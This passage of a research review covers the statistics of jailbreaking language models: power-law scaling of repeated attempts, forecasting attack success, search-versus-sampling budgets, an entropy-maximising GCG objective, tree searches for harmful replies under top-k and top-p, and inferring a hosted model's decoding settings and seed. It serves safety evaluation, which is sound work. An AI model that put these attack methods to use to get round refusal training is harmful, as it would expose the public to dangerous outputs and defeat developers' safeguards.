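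A power law is surprising here because the probability that all *N* attempts fail on any single request falls exponentially, as $(1-p)^N$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the power law to the spread of *p* across requests. After *N* attempts, the attacker has probably succeeded on requests with *p* well above 1/*N*, and the remaining requests mostly have *p* below 1/*N*. Suppose 10% of requests have *p* below 0.01 and 1% have *p* below 0.0001. Then roughly 10% remain after 100 attempts and 1% after 10,000, so the remaining share follows a power law with exponent 0.5.

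The power law thus depends on having enough very hard requests. The same paper found that success rates on Llama 3 8B lacked this tail of small probabilities, and that the model's results under Best-of-N jailbreaking did not follow a power law.

### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

Measuring success within 1,000 attempts directly takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to predict it from fewer attempts. Estimating each request's *p* from, say, 100 attempts and inserting it into the formula fails for hard requests. A request with *p* = 0.005 has a 61% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts, and the formula then predicts zero success for any *N*. With 1,000 attempts, the same request would actually produce at least one success 99% of the time.

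Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead estimate how *p* is distributed over all the requests. They assume that attempts are independent and that *p* follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The parameter α describes how common very small values of *p* are. For large *N*, the share of requests on which every attempt fails is then

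$$1 - S_N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)} \, N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Their preferred forecast estimates α from *n* attempts per request and starts from the success rate already measured, $S_n$:

$$S_N \approx 1 - (1 - S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 100 attempts succeed on 60% of requests and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% for 1,000 attempts. A larger α means faster growth. (One passage of the paper states the opposite, which contradicts its own formula.)

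Feng and colleagues tested the method with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, its predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. For GPT-4.1-mini and one of the judges, the results were:

| Attack | Measured, 1,000 attempts | Obvious method | Beta method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text changes | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
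| Suffixes from a trained generator | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Prompts rewritten by a reasoning model | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

With one attempt, the trained generator succeeded more often than random text changes, but by 15 attempts the random changes succeeded more often. Anyone who tested only one attempt would therefore have misjudged which attack poses the greater risk to a model that people can query repeatedly.

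The Beta method's forecast was too low in nine of the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. One possible reason, according to Biroli, is that the exponent is not constant. In Biroli's statistical model, the logarithm of *p* is roughly normally distributed across requests, which makes extremely hard requests rarer than a power law implies. Failures then disappear faster and faster as *N* grows. In one experiment, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

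Biroli fitted both methods to results from up to 100 variants of each request on two Qwen models, then extrapolated to 10,000 variants with one reply each. Fitting Biroli's own method took 300 replies to each variant, or up to 30,000 per request. The Beta method's estimates of the share of requests still unbroken were off by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other, compared with about 1.2 on both for Biroli's method. Biroli's method also did better under a stricter judge, which matters because a human check found that only 14% of the main judge's positive verdicts on one model were correct. The experiments mostly added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, and covered only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

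Biroli also points out that a finite set of requests distorts the end of the curve. Once the attack has probably succeeded on every request but the hardest, the measured failure rate depends on that request alone and declines exponentially. A change in the curve at very large *N* may therefore reflect the size of the benchmark rather than the model.

### Forecasting across many different prompts

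A deployed model receives many different prompts, and most of them only once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. If *n* prompts have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and each gets one sampled reply, the probability of seeing the behaviour at least once is

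$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

This becomes the earlier formula when all the probabilities are equal. It can be high even if no single prompt is likely to work. Much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a small test may contain none of them. Jones and colleagues need to know how large *p* gets among the most dangerous prompts, while Feng and colleagues need to know how many requests have a *p* near zero.

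The forecasting method ranks the tested prompts by elicitation probability and extrapolates from the ten highest. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions $-\log Q(n)$ falls as a power of *n*. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0003 and one in 1,000 has one above 0.018. The negative logarithm has halved, from about 8 to about 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in *n*, one prompt in 10,000 will exceed 0.14 and one in 100,000 will exceed 0.37. A developer could thus predict that some prompts will work more than a third of the time after testing only prompts that nearly always fail.

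Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the log-probability of one specific harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical model. The simpler model also underestimated the risk more often, which is the more dangerous error. It did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

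In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would work more than half the time. All these tests assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones. An attacker who changes strategy after each failure breaks that assumption, and users who find new applications for a model may break it too. The forecasts also cover at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test set, far fewer than the billions that deployed models receive.

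### Dividing compute between search and sampling

Searching for a better prompt raises *p*, while sampling more replies raises *N*. Both cost compute, so an attacker with a fixed budget has to divide it between them. Beyer and colleagues write this as a choice of the number of search steps *T* and the number of replies $n_t$ to sample after each step, subject to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( C^{\text{search}}_t + n_t \, C^{\text{sample}}_t \right) \le B$$

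where the *C* terms are the costs of one search step and one reply, and *B* is the budget. Ordinary GCG takes hundreds of steps and samples one greedy reply at the end. Best-of-N jailbreaking does no search and takes one reply to each of thousands of prompts.

Beyer and colleagues ran five published attacks on four open-weight models, using the first 100 HarmBench requests. They left each attack's prompt search unchanged but kept every intermediate prompt, sampled many replies to each at temperature 0.7, and scored the replies with an automatic judge. The resulting data, more than 5 billion tokens, let them work out what an attacker would have achieved with any division of the budget between searching and sampling.

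A single search step used as much compute as generating 35 to 392 additional replies of 256 tokens, depending on the attack. At 92 replies per step, a 250-step GCG run uses as much compute as 23,000 replies, and stopping ten steps early would free enough for 920. The table gives the success rate on a single attempt, then the success rate within 50 attempts. Two of the models had extra protection, one from circuit breakers and the other from the recovery training that Qi and colleagues proposed.

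| Attack | Cost of a step, in replies | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | Llama 2 7B, recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 322 | 61% → 96% | 71% → 96% | 1% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| BEAST | 45 | 9% → 27% | 21% → 52% | 1% → 3% | 0% → 4% |
| PAIR | 35 | 18% → 44% | 12% → 36% | 1% → 5% | 2% → 12% |
| GCG | 92 | 25% → 73% | 32% → 65% | 3% → 12% | 6% → 37% |
| GCG with REINFORCE | 392 | 37% → 84% | 37% → 68% | 4% → 13% | 12% → 54% |

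The 49 extra replies took less compute than two search steps of any attack. With total compute held equal, adding sampling raised success by up to 37 percentage points. An attacker could instead match the original attack's results with up to about 100 times less compute. This took 100 to 200 replies per request, and for more ambitious goals, even more sampling worked better, up to the 500 replies tested. It made little difference whether the attacker sampled all the replies at the end, spread them evenly over the search, or concentrated them in the last few steps.

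The gains come from repetition, because attacks were no more successful with a single sampled reply than with a greedy one. Across all experiments, attacks succeeded 16.4% of the time with greedy replies and 14.1% with single sampled replies, a difference that could be due to chance.

Under GCG, Gemma 3 1B looks safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one attempt (25% against 32%) but less safe with 50 (73% against 65%). Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's tendency to give rare but severe replies. Gemma had more requests with a *p* that was small but large enough to matter over 50 attempts, while Llama's successes were concentrated on fewer requests. With 100 requests, a gap of eight points is weak evidence alone, although a second set of GCG figures in the paper shows the same reversal. None of the other four attacks reversed the ranking, and under BEAST Gemma looked safer with both one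 attempt and 50.

### What the search changes

The replies fell into three rough groups: refusals, compliant replies that were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful answers. A reply can succeed only if it does not refuse, so its chance of success is a product:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{no refusal}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{no refusal})$$

Beyer and colleagues found that GCG made models refuse less often but barely changed the share of non-refusals that were harmful, except on the recovery-trained Llama 2. For example, if a search raises the share of non-refusals from 10% to 40%, and 30% of non-refusals are harmful both before and after, the success rate rises from 3% to 12%.

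The REINFORCE version of GCG, which rewards harmful answers directly, showed the same pattern, even when the search used the same judge as the final evaluation. This suggests that the pattern isn't due only to standard GCG's target opening, which rewards agreement and ignores what follows. Beyer and colleagues have no explanation for the pattern.

Most of the searches also barely improved their prompts. Beyer and colleagues compared the prompt at each step with the first one, sampling 50 replies to each, and found consistent improvement only with GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR. PAIR samples a reply at every step, so some of its apparent progress comes from more attempts. AutoDAN's hand-written starting prompts already worked well on the two unprotected models, which left little room for improvement.

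The success rates depend on an automatic judge that made many mistakes. Two people reviewed 400 replies that it had counted as successes. They agreed with it on 59% of the greedy replies, and on 54% of the sampled replies that were the only success among many samples. Correcting for these errors lowered GCG's success rate within 50 attempts on Llama 3.1 8B only from 65% to 62%, because most successful runs contained several harmful replies. But the correction assumes that the judge's errors are independent, so it would be too small if the judge repeatedly misclassified similar replies to the same request. It also lowers the one-shot rates by only about a fifth, whereas a precision of 59% would lower them by two fifths.

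All four models in the main experiments had fewer than 10 billion parameters and came from the Gemma and Llama families. As a check, Beyer and colleagues ran BEAST and PAIR on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and sampling also gave large gains there. They did not test proprietary models, top-k or top-p sampling, or attacks that choose between searching and sampling while running.

### Maximising the entropy of the first token

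An attacker who plans to sample many replies doesn't need a harmful reply to be the most likely one. Beyer and colleagues therefore propose searching for prompts that make the model's first token as unpredictable as possible. The measure is entropy, which for probabilities $p_i$ is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The sum covers only allowed tokens, which exclude control tokens such as the one that ends the reply. The search needs neither a target opening nor a judge.

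In the reading-club example, the probabilities of "Sorry", "No", "Sure" and "Well" were 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, with an entropy of 0.95. The maximum entropy for four tokens is 1.39, when each has a probability of 0.25. A prompt that made the four tokens equally likely would raise the chance that at least one of ten replies begins with "Sure" from about 60% to 94%. Maximizing entropy requires no information about which opening leads to the murderer's name.

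Beyer and colleagues ran GCG with both objectives. Each cell gives the success rate for the usual target opening, followed by the rate for entropy:

| Model | 5 steps, 50 attempts | 250 steps, 50 attempts | 250 steps, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 44% / 56% | 87% / 79% | 20% / 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% / 64% | 79% / 84% | 37% / 29% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 7% / 3% | 11% / 7% | 2% / 1% |
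| Llama 2 7B, recovery training | 4% / 5% | 52% / 55% | 4% / 1% |

The entropy objective worked faster on the two unprotected models, and after 250 steps the two objectives were about equally effective on every model except the one with circuit breakers. With one attempt, the entropy objective did worse on every model, as expected, because it only makes the openings of replies more varied. Extending it to later tokens didn't improve the results and sometimes made the replies incoherent.

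The result on the recovery-trained Llama 2 is notable because that model had learned to refuse even after a harmful opening. Beyer and colleagues suspect that its training examples, which came from one jailbroken model, covered too narrow a range of openings. High entropy produces a wider range of openings, and the resulting answers are closer to the model's normal style than those that start with a prescribed phrase.

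Raising the temperature also makes the first token less predictable, but it does the same to every later token. Suppose an answer needs 100 further tokens, and at each step the model chooses between the right token, with probability 0.99, and a single wrong one. At temperature 1, all 100 are right 37% of the time. At temperature 2, the probability of each right token falls to 0.91, and the chance that all 100 are right is less than one in 10,000. On Llama 3.1 8B, success within 1,000 attempts at the unmodified requests peaked near temperature 1 and dropped sharply above it as the text became incoherent.

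Biroli's model also suggests a limit to how far raising the temperature can increase a prompt's success probability. It gives that probability as $e^{-\alpha - \eta/T}$, where *T* is the temperature and α and η measure two kinds of resistance (this α is unrelated to the Beta distribution's). Raising *T* shrinks η/*T* but leaves α unchanged, so the probability cannot exceed $e^{-\alpha}$. In tests at five temperatures, the estimates of α stayed nearly constant, as the model requires.

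Beyer and colleagues compare the entropy objective's 84% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B with plain sampling, which reached 46% within 50 attempts and 65% within 1,000. The comparison favours the entropy objective if the attacker is limited by the number of queries. It is less favourable if compute is the limit, because 250 search steps take far more compute than 1,000 replies. A shorter search of five steps with 50 replies succeeded on 64% of requests, about the same as 1,000 plain replies. If an entropy step takes about as much compute as an ordinary GCG step, this shorter search uses roughly as much as 510 replies, so its compute advantage over plain sampling is at most about a factor of two.

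## Which outputs a decoding rule leaves reachable

A success rate measures how often a model gives a harmful reply. The decoding rule also affects whether the model can give one at all. Under plain sampling it always can, since no token has a probability of exactly zero. Greedy decoding allows only one reply to each prompt. Top-k and top-p lie between these extremes, and they exclude different replies.

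### The reply tree

All possible replies to a prompt form a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch adds one token, and a complete reply is a path from the root. Top-k and top-p prune this tree.

Suppose the reading-club assistant opens with "Sorry" with probability 0.97. Top-p with *p* = 0.9 keeps only "Sorry", because that token alone exceeds the threshold, so every reply opens with it no matter how many are sampled. Top-k with *k* = 10 also keeps the next nine tokens, however unlikely they are. If those nine share a probability of 0.02, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 sampled replies opens with one of them. Several of the nine may begin refusals too, but if one of them is "Sure", repeated sampling will eventually produce a reply that opens with it.

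When many tokens are about equally likely, top-p is looser than top-k. If 100 tokens have a probability of 0.01 each, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps 90 of them, while top-k with k = 10 keeps ten. Holtzman and colleagues found that the set holding most of the probability usually had between one and a thousand tokens. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) reports that in Google's Gemma, three tokens are enough on average to reach a total probability of 0.9. Top-p therefore prunes most where the model is most confident, such as in a well-trained refusal.

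With top-p set to 0.9 and temperature set to 1, an adversarial prompt that lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 0.97 to 0.89 makes top-p keep at least one other token. Temperature also affects which tokens top-p keeps, because software typically applies it first, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. If only one other token is possible, top-p excludes it at temperature 0.6 when "Sorry" has an original probability of 0.79, but at temperature 2 "Sorry" needs 0.99.

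### The jailbreak oracle problem

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) formalized reachability in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*. Given a model, a prompt *x*, a decoding rule *D* and a judge *J*, does any reply *y* satisfy both of these conditions?

$$P_D(y \mid x) \ge \tau(|y|) \quad \text{and} \quad J(x, y) = 1$$

Lin and colleagues use the term "jailbreak oracle" for a procedure that determines whether a model has a reply that is likely enough and that the judge counts as harmful.

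The threshold τ depends on the reply's length |*y*| because longer replies are less probable. If every token in a typical reply has a probability of 0.9, its first 20 tokens have a joint probability of 0.12 and its first 200 about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A fixed threshold of one in a million would exclude every typical 200-token reply, yet admit 20-token replies 100,000 times less likely than a typical one. Lin and colleagues instead set

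$$\tau(n) = \varepsilon \, L_n$$

where $L_n$ is the average probability of the first *n* tokens of a sampled reply, and ε is how much less likely than this average a harmful reply may be.

The problem is trivial under greedy decoding because the judge has only one reply to read. With top-k at *k* = 10, a 20-token reply can take 10²⁰ paths, and checking a billion per second would take about 3,000 years. Under top-p, the number of allowed tokens at each step depends on the model's confidence. During their searches, Lin and colleagues counted an average of 2.33 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.77 for the 70-billion-parameter version. If every step had exactly that many, 20 tokens would allow about 22 million paths on the smaller model and 90,000 on the larger.

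### A prioritised search

Lin and colleagues built a program called BOA to search this tree when evaluating a model. It works in two phases:

1. BOA samples a few replies in the ordinary way and stops if the judge accepts one that meets the threshold.
2. Otherwise it explores partial replies in order of promise. To score a partial reply, it generates several continuations and averages the judge's ratings of them. It discards any path whose probability falls below the threshold.

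In its second phase, BOA gives all allowed tokens an equal chance near the start of a reply, where refusal training has the most effect, because ordinary sampling would mostly return to the same refusals. After that, it follows the model's probabilities to keep the text coherent. BOA gives low priority to partial replies that look like refusals, but keeps them because models sometimes refuse and then comply.

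The tests covered 128 harmful requests, with ε = 10⁻⁴ and ten minutes per request. The discovery rate is the share of requests for which the search found a harmful reply. For comparison, Lin and colleagues also used ordinary sampling until it had found a harmful reply or processed as many tokens as BOA. Each model ran under a standard decoding rule, usually its default:

| Model | Limits on tokens | Ordinary sampling | BOA |
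|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | top-p 0.6 | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | top-p 0.9 | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | top-p 0.9 | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | top-p 0.9 | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 4.7% | 7.8% |

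The search clearly outperformed sampling on two models, finding harmful replies to 16 more requests on Llama 3.1 8B and nine more on Qwen 3. On each of the other models, it added only three to five. The gain on Llama 2 was four requests, though Lin and colleagues report it as an improvement of about 80%.

Vicuna has the strictest top-p threshold in the table and by far the highest discovery rate. Top-p keeps only the most probable tokens, so when a model is much more likely to comply than to refuse, this filtering removes the refusals.

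### Results by decoding rule

On Llama 3.1 8B, Lin and colleagues found a discovery rate of 24.2% under the default top-p rule and over 90% with top-k at *k* = 5, 10 and 20. They attribute the difference to top-p removing the alternatives to a confident refusal, as in the example of "Sorry" at 0.97, while top-k keeps some of them at every step.

Shallow refusal training makes these alternatives more dangerous. With ε = 10⁻⁴, a reply can include one token of probability 0.005 and still meet the threshold if the rest of it is about as likely as usual, but two such tokens would bring it below. If the first token decides between refusal and compliance, one unlikely token may be enough for the search to find a compliant reply.

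*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) describes a very improbable token that was consistently among the model's top ten and led to a harmful reply whenever it appeared. Top-k sampling with *k* = 10 would always allow that token, while top-p sampling would exclude it whenever the combined probability of the tokens ranked above it already reached the threshold.

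The figure of over 90% still needs careful interpretation, for two reasons. First, Lin and colleagues don't report how often ordinary top-k sampling produces harmful replies, so the figure shows that such replies exist but not how often a user would see one. Second, their definition of $L_n$ depends on the decoding rule. Each sampled reply tends to be less likely when a rule allows more tokens, so if they recalculated $L_n$ for top-k, the search could also accept less likely replies.

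The third reason is the judge. In an efficiency test, BOA ran its judge on an average of 9,726 sequences per request, and it stops at the first one the judge accepts. If the judge wrongly accepted one harmless sequence in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would accept at least one of 9,726 harmless sequences 62% of the time. Lin and colleagues chose the language model behind their judge because it gave the highest discovery rate, 70%, in a trial on Llama 2. The lowest rate, 35%, came from a simple word filter. Choosing by discovery rate favours lenient judges as well as accurate ones.

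But judge errors probably don't explain the whole effect. Lin and colleagues tested a model with latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to stay safe under disturbances to its internal activations. BOA found no harmful replies from this model under the default rule, and found them for only three of the 128 requests with top-k at *k* = 5. However, the judge has fewer chances to err when a model refuses along nearly every branch. The result also shows that top-k doesn't make a model unsafe by itself, since the replies on the extra branches depend on training.

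Ordinary sampling also draws harmful replies to more requests when the decoding rule allows more tokens. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) sampled 64 replies to each request on Qwen2.5-7B. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose steadily as they raised the top-p threshold or the temperature, on all four collections of requests. They call this repeated sampling output-space search because it varies the replies to a fixed prompt, whereas most attacks vary the prompt.

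On Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found no harmful reply to 30 of the 128 requests under the default decoding rule, but found one for each under other settings. Lin and colleagues suggest that safety training has overfitted to the default rule. A simpler explanation is that the other settings let the model choose from more tokens, which would produce the same pattern even if the developers had never used the default rule in training.

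BOA also finds harmful replies to adversarial prompts more often than greedy decoding does. On Llama 3.1, prompts from GCG with AdvPrefix succeeded on 25.0% of requests under greedy decoding and 39.1% under BOA. On Qwen 3, the success rate for prompts from Tree of Attacks with Pruning rose from 13.3% to 46.9%. Lin and colleagues conclude that adversarial prompts open many paths to a harmful reply. But without adversarial prompts, BOA reached 24.2% on Llama 3.1 and 21.1% on Qwen 3, so the prompts added about 15 and 26 percentage points.

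### How rare a reachable reply can be

Lin and colleagues' threshold is relative to the probability of a typical reply, so they are wrong to describe ε = 10⁻⁴ as corresponding to jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 replies. In the example where tokens have probability 0.9, a 200-token reply at the threshold would appear about once in 14 trillion attempts. They also measured $L_n$ on harmless prompts, although their definition uses the prompt under test. Refusals are usually more predictable than ordinary answers, so using harmless prompts probably lowers the threshold further.

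BOA found some harmful replies that are at least as likely as the average harmless one. Its discovery rate on Llama 3.1 8B was 12.5% with ε = 1, which requires that likelihood, and 31.3% with ε = 10⁻⁸.

The oracle problem leaves out the total probability of all harmful replies, which matters to an attacker who samples many times. Suppose one prompt has a single harmful reply with probability 10⁻³, and another has a million harmful replies with probability 10⁻⁸ each. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the oracle's answer is yes for the first prompt and no for the second, even though the second is ten times as likely to produce a harmful reply.

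Nazeri and colleagues show that a partly explored tree gives a lower bound on this total. The harmful replies found so far are distinct outcomes, so their probabilities add up, and further exploration can only raise the sum. With top-k at 10 or 20 and 1,000 generated tokens per test, their non-zero bounds ranged from about 10⁻⁶ down to 10⁻³⁴. For Microsoft's Phi-4 at temperature 1, one bound was 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If that were the true probability, a service that answered this prompt a billion times a day would produce a harmful reply about once in 120 years. The true probability could be much higher, since ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens showed only that it was probably below 0.26.

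Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, compared models by this total. They kept at most two tokens per step and stopped after eight steps, so each tree had at most 256 paths. Greedy decoding gave no harmful replies to 100 requests on any of four models, but the average harmful probability in the tree was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B. Eight tokens can show that a reply is starting to comply but seldom contain a harmful answer. The measure still predicted full replies fairly well. Across 540 combinations of request and jailbreak template per model, its rank correlation with success in 100 sampled replies was between 0.53 and 0.73.

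The pruning leaves out an unknown share of the probability. Kapoor and colleagues stop adding tokens at a step once the probabilities of those kept add up to 0.99. If two tokens always reached that total, the tree would hold at least $0.99^8$, or 92%, of the probability, but it may hold less if two tokens fall short at any step.

Rare replies can also appear without a guided search. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, greedy decoding gave harmful replies to 1.6% of requests, but 74.0% had at least one harmful reply among the samples. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. Errors in judging harmfulness also accumulate over 10,000 samples, so some of the requests counted may have had no truly harmful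 reply.

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of rare harmful replies with fewer samples by sampling from a copy of the model altered to be less safe, then correcting for the alteration. If the copy gives a harmful reply with probability 0.1 and the original gives it with probability 0.00001, each appearance in the copy's samples counts as 0.0001 of a harmful reply. This method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

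### When the search finds nothing

A single reply is enough to prove a positive answer to the oracle problem, and anyone can read it, recompute its probability and check the judge's verdict. A negative answer is harder to prove because it requires searching every path above the threshold. Lin and colleagues therefore distinguish a search that finishes without finding anything from one that runs out of time.

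On Llama 3.1 8B, 69.5% of the 128 searches under the default rule ran out of time and 24.2% found a harmful reply. The other eight finished without finding one, compared with 58 on the 70-billion-parameter version. BOA had a larger tree to search on the smaller model because the rule allowed more tokens per step and the refusals were longer.

Lin and colleagues suggest that developers could use BOA to prove that no jailbreak with a probability above 10⁻⁶ exists for a given set of prompts. But few of their searches on Llama 3.1 8B came close to such a proof, and they also call BOA "a falsification tool rather than a formal verifier". Even a finished search would cover only the tested prompts, decoding rule and judge. It also wouldn't rule out that many harmful replies, each below the threshold, add up to a substantial risk.

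## Inferring, predicting or replacing the sampler

Lin and colleagues knew each model's decoding rule when they searched its reply tree. Someone who attacks a hosted model may know neither the rule nor where the server gets its random numbers. Researchers have made three separate claims about this part of the system:

- An outsider can infer the decoding settings from the model's replies.
- An outsider can predict the random numbers that select the tokens.
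- An intruder in the server's software can replace those random numbers.

There is good evidence that an attacker can infer the sampler's settings, at least for the models of 2023. Predicting the sampler requires more information than a remote service normally reveals. Replacing it works, but requires access that would already let the attacker rewrite the output.

### Estimating the settings from replies

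A decoding rule affects how often each token appears. In *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023) send the same prompt many times, request one further token each time, and count the results. If the token never varies, the system uses greedy decoding or beam search. If it varies, the number of different tokens helps distinguish top-k from top-p sampling. Top-k with *k* = 30 allows exactly 30 tokens at every step, so every prompt eventually yields 30 different tokens, whereas under top-p the number differs between prompts.

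For GPT-2, Naseh and colleagues used the following numbers of queries to find *k*:

| True *k* | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 700 | 1,500 |
| 60 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| 80 | 4,000 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 8,000 | 20,000 |

The counts rise faster than *k* because the attacker has to wait for the rarest token that the rule allows. If that token has a probability of 0.5%, there is a 3% chance that it won't appear in 700 replies. If its probability is 0.1%, that chance rises to 50%. A temperature of 0.8 makes rare tokens rarer.

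In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reduce the number of queries by choosing prompts after which many tokens are about equally likely, such as a request for random adverbs. If 100 allowed tokens were exactly equally likely, an attacker would need about 520 replies on average to see them all. On four open models with *k* between 1 and 500, their estimates of *k* were off by 0.9 to 2.3 on average.

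Temperature changes the ratios between token frequencies, whereas truncation leaves the ratios between the surviving tokens alone. Let $p_i$ and $p_j$ be the model's own probabilities for two tokens and $f_i$ and $f_j$ their observed frequencies. The temperature is then

$$T = \frac{\ln(p_i / p_j)}{\ln(f_i / f_j)}$$

The reading-club assistant's logits for "Sorry" and "No" are 2 and 1, a difference of 1. If 865 of 1,000 replies open with "Sorry" and 117 with "No", the natural logarithm of the ratio of those counts is about 2. Dividing the logit difference by this logarithm gives a temperature of about 0.5. Naseh and colleagues found that 1,000 queries were too few for an acceptable estimate on GPT-2, but 10,000 gave errors of about 0.01.

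After correcting for temperature, the attacker can divide a token's probability before truncation by its observed frequency to get the total probability of the tokens that top-p kept. In the reading-club example, a threshold of 0.9 raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.644 to 0.665, which gives a total of 0.97. The total is usually above the threshold because top-p keeps the token that crosses it, so one prompt gives only an upper limit on *p*. Further prompts can tighten that limit.

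An attacker needs the model's own probabilities to calculate temperature and top-p, and can get them from a service that returns log-probabilities or approximate them with a similar open model. Finding *k* by counting requires only the model's text output.

In one test, Naseh and colleagues correctly identified the combination of decoding methods in all 100 randomly configured systems, which they had set up themselves. They did not attack any real deployment. Ippolito and colleagues tried their method on the December 2022 and January 2023 versions of ChatGPT. Four prompts gave estimates of *p* between 0.74 and 0.86, averaging 0.81. They could not verify this figure, and they had to assume that ChatGPT's underlying probabilities resembled those of the GPT-3 model they used for comparison.

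Some server behaviour can make these methods give wrong results. If a server reuses its seed or returns a stored reply to a repeated prompt, sampling looks like greedy decoding. If it spreads requests over several models that each decode greedily, the result can look like top-k sampling.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), a later paper with a more modest goal, presents a statistical test that can detect a change in temperature or top-p by comparing replies with those from a default configuration. In trials on two open models, the test detected such changes more reliably than two older tests. It does not estimate the new values, so it is more useful to a customer checking a provider than to an attacker who wants the settings.

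### What the settings are worth to an attacker

Naseh and colleagues were mainly concerned about companies copying each other's decoding settings. They estimate that comparing nine configurations with human raters could cost a company $63,000. A competitor could copy the chosen settings with about 400,000 short queries in the worst case, which would have cost $40 on the most expensive GPT-3 model of the time. Ippolito and colleagues add that knowing the decoding rule makes generated text easier to detect and can expose answers that truncation suppresses. When they repeatedly asked ChatGPT to roll a twenty-sided die, it gave only 14 of the 20 possible results, although the model's own preferences may also have contributed.

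Knowing the decoding settings helps a jailbreak attacker choose between rewriting a prompt and repeating it. Repeating it is more promising under top-k sampling than under greedy decoding or a strict top-p threshold. But the attacker also needs to know how much probability the model assigns to refusing, which the settings do not show.

Estimating the settings also takes thousands of queries. An attacker who instead sent the harmful request itself 8,000 times would find out whether repetition worked, and might get the answer. Estimation makes more sense for someone who plans many attacks on one service, because a single estimate can be reused for all of them and can be obtained with harmless prompts. Neither Naseh and colleagues nor Ippolito and colleagues tested whether such estimates improve a jailbreak.

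A provider can distort the estimates by adding noise. Naseh and colleagues replaced generated tokens at random with probability 0.1. The attack then estimated a temperature of 0.8 as 0.92 and a top-p threshold of 0.8 as 0.90, while a standard measure of text quality worsened only slightly. They did not report a test against an attacker who tries to correct for the noise.

### Predicting the random draws

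An attacker who knows the settings knows the probability of each token but not which token comes next. The attacker would also need the state of the random number generator to predict that token. The state is the stored numbers from which the generator computes all its later output.

Suppose an outsider knew that the next draw for the reading-club assistant would be 0.90. At temperature 1 that draw selects "Sure", which normally has a 9% chance, so the outsider could guarantee it by sending the request at the right moment. The outsider would also need the model's exact probabilities and access to its sampling method, which users of the most popular commercial models lack, as Beckers notes.

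A single token usually reveals little about the draw that selected it. "Sorry" shows only that the draw was below 0.64, and a token with a probability of 0.99 excludes just 1% of the possible draws. But a long text can contain enough information to identify a short seed. Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026) found in *Steganography Without Modification* that someone with the same model, sampler and settings can often recover a 32-bit seed from a few hundred tokens of text, though not at very low temperatures.

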